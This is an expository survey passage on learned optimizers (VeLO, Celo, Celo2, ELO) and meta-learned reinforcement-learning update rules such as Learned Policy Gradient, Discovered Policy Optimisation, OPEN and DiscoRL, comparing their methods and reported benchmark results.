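*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, tested whether VeLO's performance justified the compute used to train it. The team ran VeLO on four MLCommons workloads: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet), and the molecule task (OGBG). They compared it with Adam, two Adam variants (NAdam and NAdamW) and two forms of gradient descent with momentum.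 They ran these five baselines at default settings, without tuning, which should have helped VeLO.

The losses after a fixed number of steps were as follows. Lower is better, and "best baseline" means the best of the five on that measure.

| Workload | VeLO, training | Best baseline, training | VeLO, validation | Best baseline, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
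| FastMRI | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| ImageNet | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.5017 | 1.6345 |
| OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

Picking the best of five after the fact is a little unfair to VeLO, but plain Adam by itself had a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four workloads. Results were more mixed for validation loss, which is measured on examples kept out of training. VeLO was clearly best on ImageNet, close to the best on two workloads and last of the six on OGBG.

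To compare speed, Rezk and colleagues set a target loss for each workload and measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. Scores range from 0, for an optimizer that reaches every target too late to count or not at all, to 1, for one that always reaches the target first. On training targets, Adam scored 1.00 by both time and number of steps, while VeLO scored 0.19 by time and 0 by steps. On validation targets, however, VeLO scored 0.71 by time, against 0.49 for the best baseline. Rezk and colleagues suspect that overfitting partly explains this result, because several of these networks do worse on new examples if trained too long, and a slower optimizer stops earlier.

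The scores are coarse. With only four workloads, reaching or missing one target can change a score by a quarter, and an optimizer that ends just short of a target gets no credit. Still, the loss table agrees with the scores for training.

The third finding refutes the claim, taken literally, that VeLO has no settings. The user must specify the number of training steps in advance, because VeLO's recurrent network depends on how much training remains. Rezk and colleagues tried a number that matched the full time budget and one that matched 75% of it. VeLO reached the training target only on OGBG with the full number and only on Criteo with the smaller one. In practice, having to choose this number is less of a burden than it sounds, since anyone who uses Adam with a decay schedule must choose both the length of training and a learning rate.

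The two sets of experiments share two workloads and got opposite results on both. The molecule task was VeLO's weakest for training loss in its own test, but in the Edinburgh test VeLO had the lowest training loss on that task. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched the best Adam run in training but did much worse on new images. The Edinburgh team found the reverse. The set-ups differed in tuning and training budget, among other things, so neither result is necessarily wrong. But a ranking that changes this easily does not support a general claim of superiority.

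Some of the claims about VeLO hold up. On small networks of familiar types, one VeLO run with no learning-rate search often does as well as a hand-designed optimizer after a long search over its settings. Rezk and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so their results do not contradict it. VeLO can also work well on some larger workloads. The evidence does not support the broader claims that it has no settings to tune and that it trains networks faster in general. Training VeLO was worth the computation only if it would save time on a great many new tasks, and that argument depended on the broader claims.

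### Celo: a simpler rule and 24 GPU-hours

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) instead limited meta-training to 24 hours on one graphics processor and looked for designs that transfer well within that limit. It used only four meta-training tasks, each training a network with one hidden layer of 32 units to classify 8-by-8-pixel images. The outer loop used persistent evolution strategies over unrolls of at most 2,000 steps and scored the optimizer by the average training loss over the unroll.

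The first change in Celo was to the update rule. VeLO runs a recurrent network for every block of weights, whereas Celo has only one, the scheduler, which outputs a single step-size multiplier for the whole network being trained. The scheduler's only inputs are the progress of training and the recent course of the loss. It should therefore transfer more easily to new tasks, because a falling loss looks much the same on any task, while detailed gradient statistics differ greatly. A small network still computes the update for each weight.

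They also split meta-training into two stages. The outer loop first learns the update for individual weights, then freezes it and learns the scheduler. When the outer loop trained both parts together, the learned optimizer soon overfitted the four tasks.

The third ingredient, task augmentation, came from VeLO. The program draws a random number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, divides the starting weights by $\tau$, and multiplies the stored weights by $\tau$ whenever the network runs. With $\tau = 10$, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 0.05. The network's initial outputs stay the same, but a step of 0.001 in the stored weight acts like a step of 0.01. Four tasks therefore behave like many tasks that need very different step sizes.

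Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo on 17 unseen tasks, including small language models and image networks, for 2,000 steps each. They scored each optimizer by dividing the final loss of the best Adam run by that optimizer's final loss, then averaging the middle half of the results so that a few extreme runs could not dominate. A score above 1 means the optimizer beat tuned Adam.

| Version | Score |
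|---|---|
| Celo | 1.20 |
| Celo without task augmentation | 1.07 |
| Adam with a learned scheduler | 1.06 |
| Learned update without a scheduler | 0.99 |
| Celo with both parts trained together | 0.89 |

The learned update alone performed about as well as Adam with a well-chosen learning rate. The gain came from combining a learned update with a learned schedule and training the two separately. Celo also reached Adam's final loss in a little over half as many steps.

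Celo's reported win was over a smaller copy of VeLO that Moudgil and colleagues had retrained on the same four tasks. The copy scored 1.00. The comparison shows that Celo makes better use of a small compute budget, but it doesn't show that 24 hours of meta-training beat the original VeLO. In their next paper, three of the same researchers wrote that low-compute methods such as Celo still fell somewhat short of VeLO, and that Celo failed on large tasks.

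### Celo2 and the transfer to 1.3 billion weights

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, blamed the learned scheduler for that failure and removed it. In Celo2 the user chooses the learning rate, and the outer loop learns only the update. The small network has two layers of eight units and outputs one number per weight. For a weight matrix $p$ with input features $F$, the step is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta_t \frac{u_t}{\lVert u_t \rVert_{\text{rms}}} - \eta_t \lambda\, p_t, \qquad u_t = \text{Orth}\big(\text{net}(F_t)\big)$$

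The last term is weight decay with strength $\lambda$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve. Dividing by the root mean square of the update makes the typical change in a weight equal to $\eta_t$, whatever the small network outputs. The network therefore determines how the changes compare with each other, but no longer how far the weights move.

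Orth stands for orthogonalization. A matrix of weight changes usually acts strongly along a few directions and weakly along the rest. Orthogonalization keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so strengths of 10 and 0.1 would both end up near 1. The idea comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024 that orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient.

Meta-training used the same four image tasks and took 4.5 GPU-hours. The outer loop updated the rule every 50 steps, within unrolls of 100 to 2,000 steps, and scored it on the average training loss.

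The largest test was on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates each for Celo2 and AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay. Celo2 trained stably and ended ahead of AdamW, while VeLO failed to train the model properly. The VeLO paper had already reported trouble above 500 million weights, so VeLO's failure was less informative than Celo2's success.

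Celo2 also worked on training runs longer than any used in its meta-training. On an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest unroll in meta-training, it beat tuned AdamW and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, it roughly matched AdamW, while agents trained with VeLO stopped improving early.

A good deal of Celo2 is hand-designed:

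| Part of the update | VeLO | Celo | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running averages of gradients | hand-designed | hand-designed | hand-designed |
| Direction for weight matrices | learned | learned | learned, then orthogonalized |
| Length of each step | mostly learned | mostly learned | normalized, with a tuned learning rate |
| Schedule over training | learned | learned | cosine curve |
| Biases and other one-dimensional weights | learned | learned | AdamW |

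One experiment nearly isolates the effect of the learned part. On a 124-million-weight language model, Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that used the same normalization, the same multiplier and the same treatment of one-dimensional weights. The only difference was that Celo2 orthogonalized a learned update, while Muon orthogonalized a plain running average. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the learned network made almost no difference to the final validation loss, which was 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Standard Celo2, which lacks the multiplier borrowed from Muon, finished slightly behind at 3.3679.

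The hand-designed parts do not fully explain its stability, however. A version called Celo2-base, which uses the learned network for every weight and omits both orthogonalization and AdamW, also trained the 124-million-weight model stably, though with a higher loss. Celo2-base does keep the normalization. In a test on a 30-million-weight language model, removing the normalization raised the loss from 3.812 to 3.961. Removing task augmentation had a much larger effect, raising the loss to 4.417.

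These tests also show some of the human effort behind the design. Moudgil and colleagues chose the size of the small network, the type of normalization and the length of one running average by checking which version trained a small language model best. These choices limited what the outer loop could learn. The outer loop itself used no text, so the meta-parameters did transfer from tiny images to language. The transfer is less impressive for the system as a whole, because its designers used text to make these choices.

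During training, Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, compared with three for Adam. Because of the orthogonalization, Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam, while Celo2-base runs as fast as Adam.

### ELO: longer unrolls and expert teachers

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published ELO (efficient long-horizon learning), a new way to meta-train existing optimizer designs. They applied it to Celo2 and to small_fc, an older, simpler learned optimizer without orthogonalization or a normalized step length. Meta-training took less than 7 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and used the same four image tasks as Celo.

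If every unroll starts from a fresh network, the outer loop wastes much of its time on early training, which the rule soon handles well, and rarely reaches the late stages where the rule goes wrong. ELO therefore saves the network from the step with the lowest loss in each unroll. The next unroll continues from that network with a probability of 80% and otherwise starts fresh.

On its own this made meta-training unstable, because an immature rule now had to cope with the hardest part of training. So Huang and colleagues added a teacher, an existing hand-designed optimizer. Let $\alpha$ rise from 0 to 1 over the course of meta-training. At every step, both the teacher and the learned optimizer propose new weights, and the network moves to a blend of the two:

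$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n+1} + \alpha\,\theta^{\text{learned}}_{n+1}$$

The outer score changes in the same proportion. At first it measures only how closely the learned update matches the teacher's in direction and length, with more weight on direction. By the end it measures only the training loss, so the rule can depart from the teacher. Adam was the best teacher for small_fc and Muon was the best for Celo2, probably because small_fc treats each weight separately and cannot easily reproduce an operation on whole matrices.

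On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 trained with ELO reached a lower validation loss than both AdamW and Muon. At 1.3 billion weights, with about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, Muon was best. The ELO version still beat AdamW and the original Celo2. On ImageNet, the share of new images classified correctly was:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
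| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ViT-B/16 is an image version of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The table doesn't include Muon, so it shows an advantage only over AdamW. The learned optimizers needed stronger random distortion of the training images than AdamW did, and Huang and colleagues used the setting that suited each optimizer.

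The jump for small_fc from 32% to 75% is perhaps the most informative result here, because the design and the kind of inputs and outputs stayed the same and only the meta-training changed. Much of the apparent weakness of learned update rules on larger networks came from how people had trained the rules. But part of the improvement came from copying a hand-designed optimizer first. In tests of the separate ingredients on a 30-million-weight language model, this teacher alone brought a large improvement, and the saved networks added more, mainly late in training.

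Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers still transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, which is consistent with Muon's return to first place at 1.3 billion weights. They expect larger meta-training runs to help but have not tried any. The Celo, Celo2 and ELO papers share an author, Eugene Belilovsky of the Mila institute in Quebec, so none of them is an independent test of the others, like the Edinburgh team's test of VeLO.

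### What each outer loop keeps and scores

In all four systems, the inner loop lowers the training loss of one network on one task. They differ in what the outer loop scores and in how often it intervenes:

| System | Kept after an unroll | Inner steps per network before an outer update | Outer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | meta-parameters | a whole lifetime, 200 to 200,000 | final training loss |
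| Celo | meta-parameters | a short window in unrolls of up to 2,000 | average training loss |
| Celo2 | meta-parameters | 50, in unrolls of 100 to 2,000 | average training loss |
| ELO | meta-parameters and one partly trained network | 50 | similarity to a teacher, later training loss |

VeLO's meta-training kept the learned rule fixed while each network trained, whereas Celo2's can change the rule up to 40 times during a single unroll of 2,000 steps. Celo2 also uses far fewer inner steps. Each of its 100,000 outer updates uses 50 steps on each of eight parallel tasks, so the whole of meta-training takes about 40 million. VeLO used more than ten times that total for a single outer update in its first phase.

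VeLO was meta-trained only on runs that started from random weights, which left it poor at continuing training that had already begun. When Metz and colleagues tried to extend finished runs on 620 tasks, VeLO did poorly unless they adjusted its step counter. When VeLO took over a network that Adam had partly trained, the loss jumped at once, and the network ended up worse than one that VeLO had trained from the beginning for the same number of steps. ELO's outer loop uses networks that are already well into training four times out of five. This might produce rules that can take over a half-trained network, but the language and ImageNet experiments don't test this because they train every network from scratch.

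## Experiments with discovered policy-update rules and the methods for finding them

VeLO and its successors turn gradients into weight changes, but people still write the loss that the gradients come from. In reinforcement learning, that loss has many hand-designed parts, and between 2020 and 2024 researchers tried replacing several of them with learned functions.

### The parts of a hand-written rule

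A basic actor-critic rule collects a batch of $B$ actions and updates the policy's weights like this:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\alpha}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} A(s_b, a_b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_b \mid s_b)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and moving $\theta$ along the gradient of its logarithm makes the action more probable. The advantage $A$ is the expected return after the action minus the expected return from that state. If an action leads to an average return of 7 in a state whose expected return is 5, its advantage is 2 and the update makes it more probable. A2C (advantage actor-critic), a common baseline, uses this update.

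PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), one of the most widely used hand-written algorithms, takes several steps on the same batch. The policy then drifts away from the one that collected the data, so PPO limits the change. Let $\rho$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

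where clip holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing at $\rho = 1.2$, so nothing pushes the probability up any further.

A search can replace any of these parts:

| Part | Hand-written version | Learned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage estimate | what followed the action, minus the critic's estimate | Learned Policy Gradient |
| Prediction targets | reward plus the discounted value of the next state | Learned Policy Gradient |
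| Loss | PPO's clipped objective | Discovered Policy Optimisation |
| Optimizer | Adam | OPEN |

### Learned Policy Gradient

Earlier searches had learned how to update a policy but relied on a hand-designed value function. In 2020, Oh and colleagues removed that as well. The agent's list of numbers with no assigned meaning is a prediction vector $y$, with 30 entries between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. One update goes like this:

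1. The agent acts for 20 steps.
2. For each step, the rule receives the reward, a flag that marks the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors $y$ for the current and next states.
3. A recurrent network reads these inputs backwards, from the last step to the first. When it reaches an action, its internal state already carries information about what happened afterwards.
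4. For each step, the network outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$.

The agent's weights then change in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s) \,\|\, \hat y)\big]$$

The first term is the policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of the advantage. The second term pulls the prediction towards its target with a strength set by $\alpha_y$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The target for one state can depend on the prediction for the next, which allows bootstrapping but does not require it. Most training episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps, but the recurrent network processes only 20 steps at a time, so it can benefit from using the predictions when it computes $\hat\pi$.

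The outer loop updated the rule using meta-gradients computed over windows of five agent updates, and the same agents then continued training under the new rule. Hundreds of agents trained in parallel, each in its own environment. Oh and colleagues used A2C to compute the meta-gradient, with an ordinary value function that was not an input to the learned rule.

Meta-training was unstable without several additions. Penalties discouraged overconfident policies and predictions, and kept the targets small. A separate search set the learning rate and $\alpha_y$ for each environment during meta-training, but people had to set both by hand for new environments.

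There were 15 training environments, five each of three kinds. In two kinds, the agent moved around a small grid and collected objects worth plus or minus one point. The objects stayed in fixed places in one kind and moved between episodes in the other. In the third, the delayed chain, the first action alone determined a reward that arrived at the end of the episode. In most environments, the agent was a table with separate entries for each state.

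Learned Policy Gradient beat A2C on most of these environments. Oh and colleagues also trained a version that learned only $\hat\pi$ and took its predictions from a conventional value function. That version did much worse than the full method and was not clearly better than A2C, so the gain depended on learning what to predict.

### Evidence for a value function

To find out what the predictions meant, Oh and colleagues froze a policy in a grid world and let the rule update only the prediction vector $y$. Some of its 30 numbers became large near rewarding squares, and these large numbers spread to neighbouring squares much as true values do.

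They then trained a small network to estimate the true values from $y$ and tested it on grid worlds it had not seen. At the rule's discount factor of 0.995, the estimates were almost as accurate as those from a conventional value-learning method. For discount factors down to 0.9, $y$ was much more informative than the conventional value. The comparison favors $y$ a little, because $y$ has 30 numbers and the conventional method had one.

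The predictions were also stable. Two vectors that started from different random values converged to nearly the same result, although the objective did not guarantee this.

These tests show that $y$ contains the information in a value function, but not how the recurrent network uses it. The poor results with a conventional value function suggest that the extra information in $y$ matters.

### Transfer to Atari and the choice of training environments

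Oh and colleagues then used the rule to train agents on 57 Atari games, which are far more complex than the meta-training environments. The agents scored above human level on 14 games. They outperformed A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout, and settled early on a poor strategy in Yars' Revenge. Overall, they still performed worse than agents trained with A2C, a fairly simple algorithm from 2016.

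The transfer is impressive for a rule learned from tables and small grids, but the team chose the best version of the rule and its settings by their scores on two Atari games. They also added a learned baseline to the policy update because it slightly improved the results.

More training environments led to more games above human level, and adding the delayed chains helped a lot. But the team tried only three sets, and each larger set also added a new kind of environment, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of their type.

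*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* meta-trained a policy-update rule on random grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Training on more grid-world levels improved transfer, but the choice of levels also mattered, since five hand-designed levels worked better than 64 random ones.

The paper's method, GROOVE, chooses levels automatically by a score called algorithmic regret. On each level, one agent trains with the current learned rule and another with a hand-written algorithm such as A2C. The score is the hand-written algorithm's final return minus the learned rule's. An impossible level scores about zero because both agents fail, while a high score means the hand-written algorithm can learn the level but the current rule cannot yet. GROOVE stores high-scoring levels and reuses them for new agents.

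The researchers also tried scoring levels by the gap to the best possible policy. This score uses more information but performed worse on all four MinAtar games. A perfect policy needs no training time, so the score probably favours levels that are too hard for any learner.

On Atari, GROOVE had a higher average score than Learned Policy Gradient on 39 games, a lower one on 17 and the same on one. Meta-training took 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 24 hours on a 16-core TPU for the original implementation. In 2023, both learned rules still performed worse than the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari.

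### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In 2022, Lu, Kuba and colleagues, in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, tried a much narrower search. They kept the hand-written advantage estimate, critic and optimizer, and searched only for a replacement for PPO's clipping. (The method's initials also stand for direct preference optimization, an unrelated way to train language models on human preferences.)

They restricted the search to a family of algorithms called Mirror Learning. For each sampled action, an algorithm in this family maximizes

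$$\rho A - f(\rho, A)$$

where $f$, the drift function, is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. It must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero where the policy has not changed. PPO's clipping is one such function. Any algorithm in the family provably never makes the policy worse and converges to the best one. The proof assumes exact advantages and a full maximization at every update, however, and real training with neural networks only approximates both.

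A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units represented $f$. Its structure enforced the conditions, and it started close to PPO's drift function. The outer loop used evolution strategies and scored each whole training run by the agent's final return. This was practical because the physics simulator Brax let the team train hundreds of agents per minute.

Meta-training used a single environment, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Lu and colleagues found two consistent differences between the learned function and PPO:

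- When an action has a positive advantage, PPO stops raising its probability at the clipping limit. The learned function keeps raising it, but with less and less force, and holds back most when the advantage is extreme. Such values may come from errors in the critic.
- When an action has a negative advantage and its probability has already fallen a long way, PPO does nothing more. The learned function pushes the probability back up, so the agent keeps trying the action now and then.

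Both differences keep the policy more random during training. Hand-written algorithms often get the same effect from an extra reward for randomness, which this search did not use.

Lu and colleagues then wrote a formula that reproduces the two differences:

$$f(\rho, A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big(x - 2\tanh(x/2)\big), & x = (\rho - 1)A, & A \ge 0 \\ \text{ReLU}\big(x - 0.6\tanh(x/0.6)\big), & x = A\log\rho, & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

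ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh is a curve that flattens out at $-1$ and 1. The slope of $\rho A - f$ shows how strongly each rule pushes a probability up (positive) or down (negative):

| Advantage | New probability ÷ old | PPO | Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

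In the third row, the larger advantage gets the weaker push. In the last row, an action that looked bad has lost half its probability, and the push now raises that probability again. With an advantage of $-1$, the push changes direction when the action's probability falls to about 56% of its old value.

The formula matched the learned network and beat PPO in most of the eight Brax environments. It used settings chosen for PPO, which should have favoured PPO. Both the formula and the network also worked on MinAtar, which consists of simplified Atari games rather than simulated robots.

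The search depended heavily on its starting point. A drift function that the team trained from scratch on five environments resembled clipping for negative advantages but performed much worse. The team also warn that the learned function could be adapted to details of Brax's version of PPO. They wrote the formula by hand, after studying plots of the network and deciding which features mattered. They left out one recurring feature, a set of spikes near $\rho = 1$, because including it did not help.

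### OPEN

The optimizer was the remaining part. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, argued that optimizers such as VeLO lack the information they need to deal with the specific difficulties of reinforcement learning. Their own optimizer, OPEN, targets three of these difficulties, the first two through its inputs and the third through its output:

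| Difficulty | What OPEN adds |
|---|---|
| Non-stationarity: the data change as the agent's behaviour changes | the share of all training completed, and the share of work on the current batch completed |
| Plasticity loss: the network becomes less able to learn new things | the dormancy of the neuron that a weight feeds into, and the depth of its layer |
| Exploration: the agent settles too early on mediocre behaviour | random changes to the policy's weights, with a learned size |

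A neuron's dormancy score is its average activity divided by the average for its layer, so an inactive neuron scores zero. Inactive neurons often receive no gradient, so ordinary gradient descent cannot revive them, but random weight changes can.

OPEN is a small recurrent network that runs separately for every weight. It also receives the gradient and several running averages of it. For weight $i$ of the policy, the update is

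$$\hat u_i = \alpha_1 m_i \exp(\alpha_2 e_i) + \alpha_3 \delta_i \epsilon$$

The network outputs $m_i$, $e_i$ and $\delta_i$, while $\epsilon$ is random noise and the three $\alpha$'s are small constants. The critic's update omits the noise. A final step subtracts the average update to keep the weights from growing out of control. The training program then subtracts the result from the weights, with PPO still supplying the loss.

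Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN with evolution strategies on the agent's final return, which took about one GPU-month. When they trained and tested it on one environment at a time, on three of four MinAtar games OPEN clearly beat every other optimizer, including Adam, VeLO and an earlier optimizer learned specifically for reinforcement learning. When a single optimizer had to handle all four games, OPEN was the only learned one with a higher combined score than Adam. However, the meta-training score divided each return by Adam's, which gave more weight to games where Adam did badly.

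They also meta-trained OPEN on grid worlds and tested it on Craftax-Classic, a survival game with very different rules. OPEN did much better than a version of Adam tuned on the same grid worlds, and only slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic. This suggests that OPEN can save some tuning on new tasks.

The inputs had their intended effects. In a shortened version of Breakout, the team trained 17 optimizers for each variant of the design. Removing the dormancy input greatly lowered the agents' returns and left far more neurons inactive. The learned noise helped in large versions of Deep Sea, a test in which the agent must take many slightly penalized steps before it finds a big reward. It slightly hurt performance in small versions, possibly because the agent kept exploring after it had found the best strategy. The standard design struggled on Deep Sea, so this test used separate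 updates for the policy and the critic.

Some of the same problems have hand-written fixes. The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Adam-Rel, which resets Adam's step count whenever the learning problem changes. The main OPEN experiments did not include Adam-Rel, so they don't show how much of OPEN's advantage a simple fix to Adam could provide. Goldie and colleagues also meta-trained each optimizer only once in those experiments because they had limited computing power.

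### Which search method works best

These projects differed in both what they learned and how they searched for it, so comparing their results does not show which search is best. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues applied several search methods to the same parts of reinforcement learning:

- **Black-box learning** trains a neural network as the rule, using evolution strategies or, for Learned Policy Gradient, meta-gradients.
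- **Black-box distillation** trains a second network, of the same size or with layers half as wide, to imitate the finished rule on artificial inputs.
- **Symbolic distillation** searches for a formula that imitates the finished rule.
- **Language-model proposal** starts from a hand-written algorithm and asks OpenAI's o3-mini to suggest improved code, with the scores of earlier attempts as feedback.

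They left out direct symbolic evolution, which mutates formulas and tests each one in full training runs. An earlier search of this kind, for an ordinary optimizer, tested 30,000 formulas, and testing a formula in reinforcement learning usually takes much more computation.

For most rules, meta-training used either Ant or the four MinAtar games. The tests also covered other Brax robots, Craftax-Classic and Cartpole, a simple balancing task. Learned Policy Gradient trained on grid worlds and was tested on MinAtar. The best methods were:

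| Learned part | On the training tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drift function for PPO | black-box rule or a distilled copy | language model |
| Simple optimizer with eight inputs | language model | language model |
| OPEN without memory | black-box rule or same-size copy | black-box rule or same-size copy |
| OPEN with memory | black-box rule | language model |
| Learned Policy Gradient | not reported | distilled copies |

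The language model did well when the rule had few, easily understood inputs and it could start from a good hand-written algorithm. It failed badly on the version of OPEN without memory, which has about 20 inputs, and many of its proposals produced errors. Goldie and colleagues did not try it on Learned Policy Gradient because no suitable starting algorithm existed for predictions without a fixed meaning.

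The language model's success on new tasks in the table is partly due to the reliability of a tuned, hand-written optimizer. Its proposed optimizers used a learning rate that people had tuned separately for each test environment, while the black-box optimizers had no such setting. The winning proposal for OPEN with memory was also very similar to Adam, its starting point.

The drift function that o3-mini proposed after training on Ant replaces PPO's hard limit with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess change in log probability. When the advantage is $-1$ and the probability has fallen by half, this formula pushes the probability back up, as Discovered Policy Optimisation does. The model may not have found this independently, since its training data may have included the 2022 paper.

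Symbolic distillation worked for the drift function, which depends on only two quantities, but failed for rules with more inputs. For OPEN on Ant, it produced a formula that amounts to a nearly constant step plus random noise. This formula cannot train a network because it contains no information about the gradient's direction. Goldie and colleagues conclude that distilling a rule into a formula is unlikely to improve its performance, contrary to earlier suggestions that simple formulas should transfer better.

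Distillation into a network of the same size sometimes improved transfer a little, perhaps because the copy smooths out quirks of the original. Distillation did not work for OPEN with memory. That optimizer runs for up to tens of thousands of steps in real training, but the copies learned from sequences of at most 100 steps.

Goldie and colleagues summarize the costs as ratings:

| Method | Environment data needed | Search time | Readability |
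|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | high | slow | bad |
| Same-size distillation | no extra | slow | bad |
| Smaller distillation | no extra | medium | bad |
| Symbolic distillation | no extra | medium to slow | medium |
| Language-model proposal | low | fast | good |

"No extra" means no data beyond that used to learn the original black-box rule, which distillation always needs first. Black-box learning therefore needs the most environment data, but it was the only method that could handle both many inputs and long training runs. Each method had only one meta-training run per rule and training set, so the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

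## DiscoRL: a reinforcement learning rule learned from populations of agents

In 2023, discovered rules still did worse on Atari games than the best human-written algorithms. DiscoRL closed that gap, at least in its developers' own tests. It follows the same plan as Learned Policy Gradient, in which one rule trains many agents and sets targets for predictions with no assigned meaning. The main change is scale. Learned Policy Gradient was learned in 15 small environments, and most of its agents were lookup tables. Oh and colleagues instead used neural-network agents, first on 57 Atari games to produce the rule Disco57 and later on 103 environments to produce Disco103.

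### What the agents predict

A2C needs only a policy and a value estimate from its agent. An agent under Disco103 has four kinds of output, which Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, describes as follows:

- the policy
- a list of 600 numbers with no assigned meaning
- predictions that depend on a possible action as well as on the state, from a recurrent network with 128 units
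- a conventional value estimate

The 600 numbers correspond to the 30 in Learned Policy Gradient, and in both cases only the rule that trains them determines what they mean.

The value estimate has a rather elaborate format. The training program first computes a target from the reward and later value estimates, then compresses it with

$$f(x) = \text{sgn}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\big) + 0.001x$$

where sgn is the sign of $x$. A value of 99 becomes about 9.1, and 9,999 becomes about 109, so one format can cover games with small and large scores. The agent has 601 outputs for this estimate, one for each whole number from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 9.1 puts 90% of the weight on 9 and 10% on 10. People designed every step of this calculation.

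### The shared meta-network

The learned rule is a neural network called the meta-network. The developer Asystemoffields reports that it has 754,778 meta-parameters in *disco-103*, a version of Disco103 for the PyTorch software library. This is much larger than the network that VeLO or Celo2 runs for each weight. DiscoRL can use a network this large because the meta-network processes an agent's experience and produces targets, and an ordinary optimizer then updates the individual weights.

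The meta-network receives the agent's action scores, rewards, advantages and other predictions, but not the observation, as in Learned Policy Gradient. It contains two recurrent networks. One has 256 units and processes a short stretch of experience. The other has 128 units and carries a state from one update to the next throughout an agent's lifetime.

One of these inputs, the advantage, depends on the conventional value estimate. Learned Policy Gradient received no value function as an input, so in this respect DiscoRL relies more on human design than its predecessor.

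### One round of discovery

The meta-network starts with random weights, and its first targets are therefore arbitrary. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, trains under this one rule. Every agent plays with its current policy, and the meta-network turns the resulting experience into targets. The agent's weights then move to reduce a loss that, in simplified form, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D\big(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta\big) + D\big(\hat y, y_\theta\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}(\theta)$$

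Here $\hat\pi$ is the target for the policy, $\hat y$ represents the targets for the predictions that have no assigned meaning, and $D$ measures the mismatch between a target and an output. The last term trains the value estimate.

Suppose an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the meta-network's target is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If $D$ is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities, the gradient for each action's score is its probability minus its target, which gives −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Gradient descent therefore raises the first score and lowers the other two. A basic policy gradient update uses only the action the agent took, whereas a target for the whole policy can also favour an action the agent did not try.

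After some updates, the outer loop has to find out whether the targets helped. The updated agents play again, and their rewards provide an estimate of performance $J$. For one agent that has made $K$ updates under the rule, the meta-gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = \nabla_\theta J(\theta_K)^\top\, \frac{d\theta_K}{d\phi}$$

The first factor describes how the expected reward depends on the weights. A program has to estimate it from sampled play, as policy gradient methods do, because it cannot differentiate through the game. It can compute the second factor exactly by working backwards through the $K$ updates. Combining the meta-gradients from all agents gives one change to the shared meta-network.

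The DeepMind software handled hundreds of agents in parallel. Besides mixed-mode differentiation and checkpointing, it saved memory by using lower-precision arithmetic for some calculations and moving parameters off the chips. Oh and colleagues also made every part of the process deterministic, so an interrupted run could resume from a saved point and give the same result.

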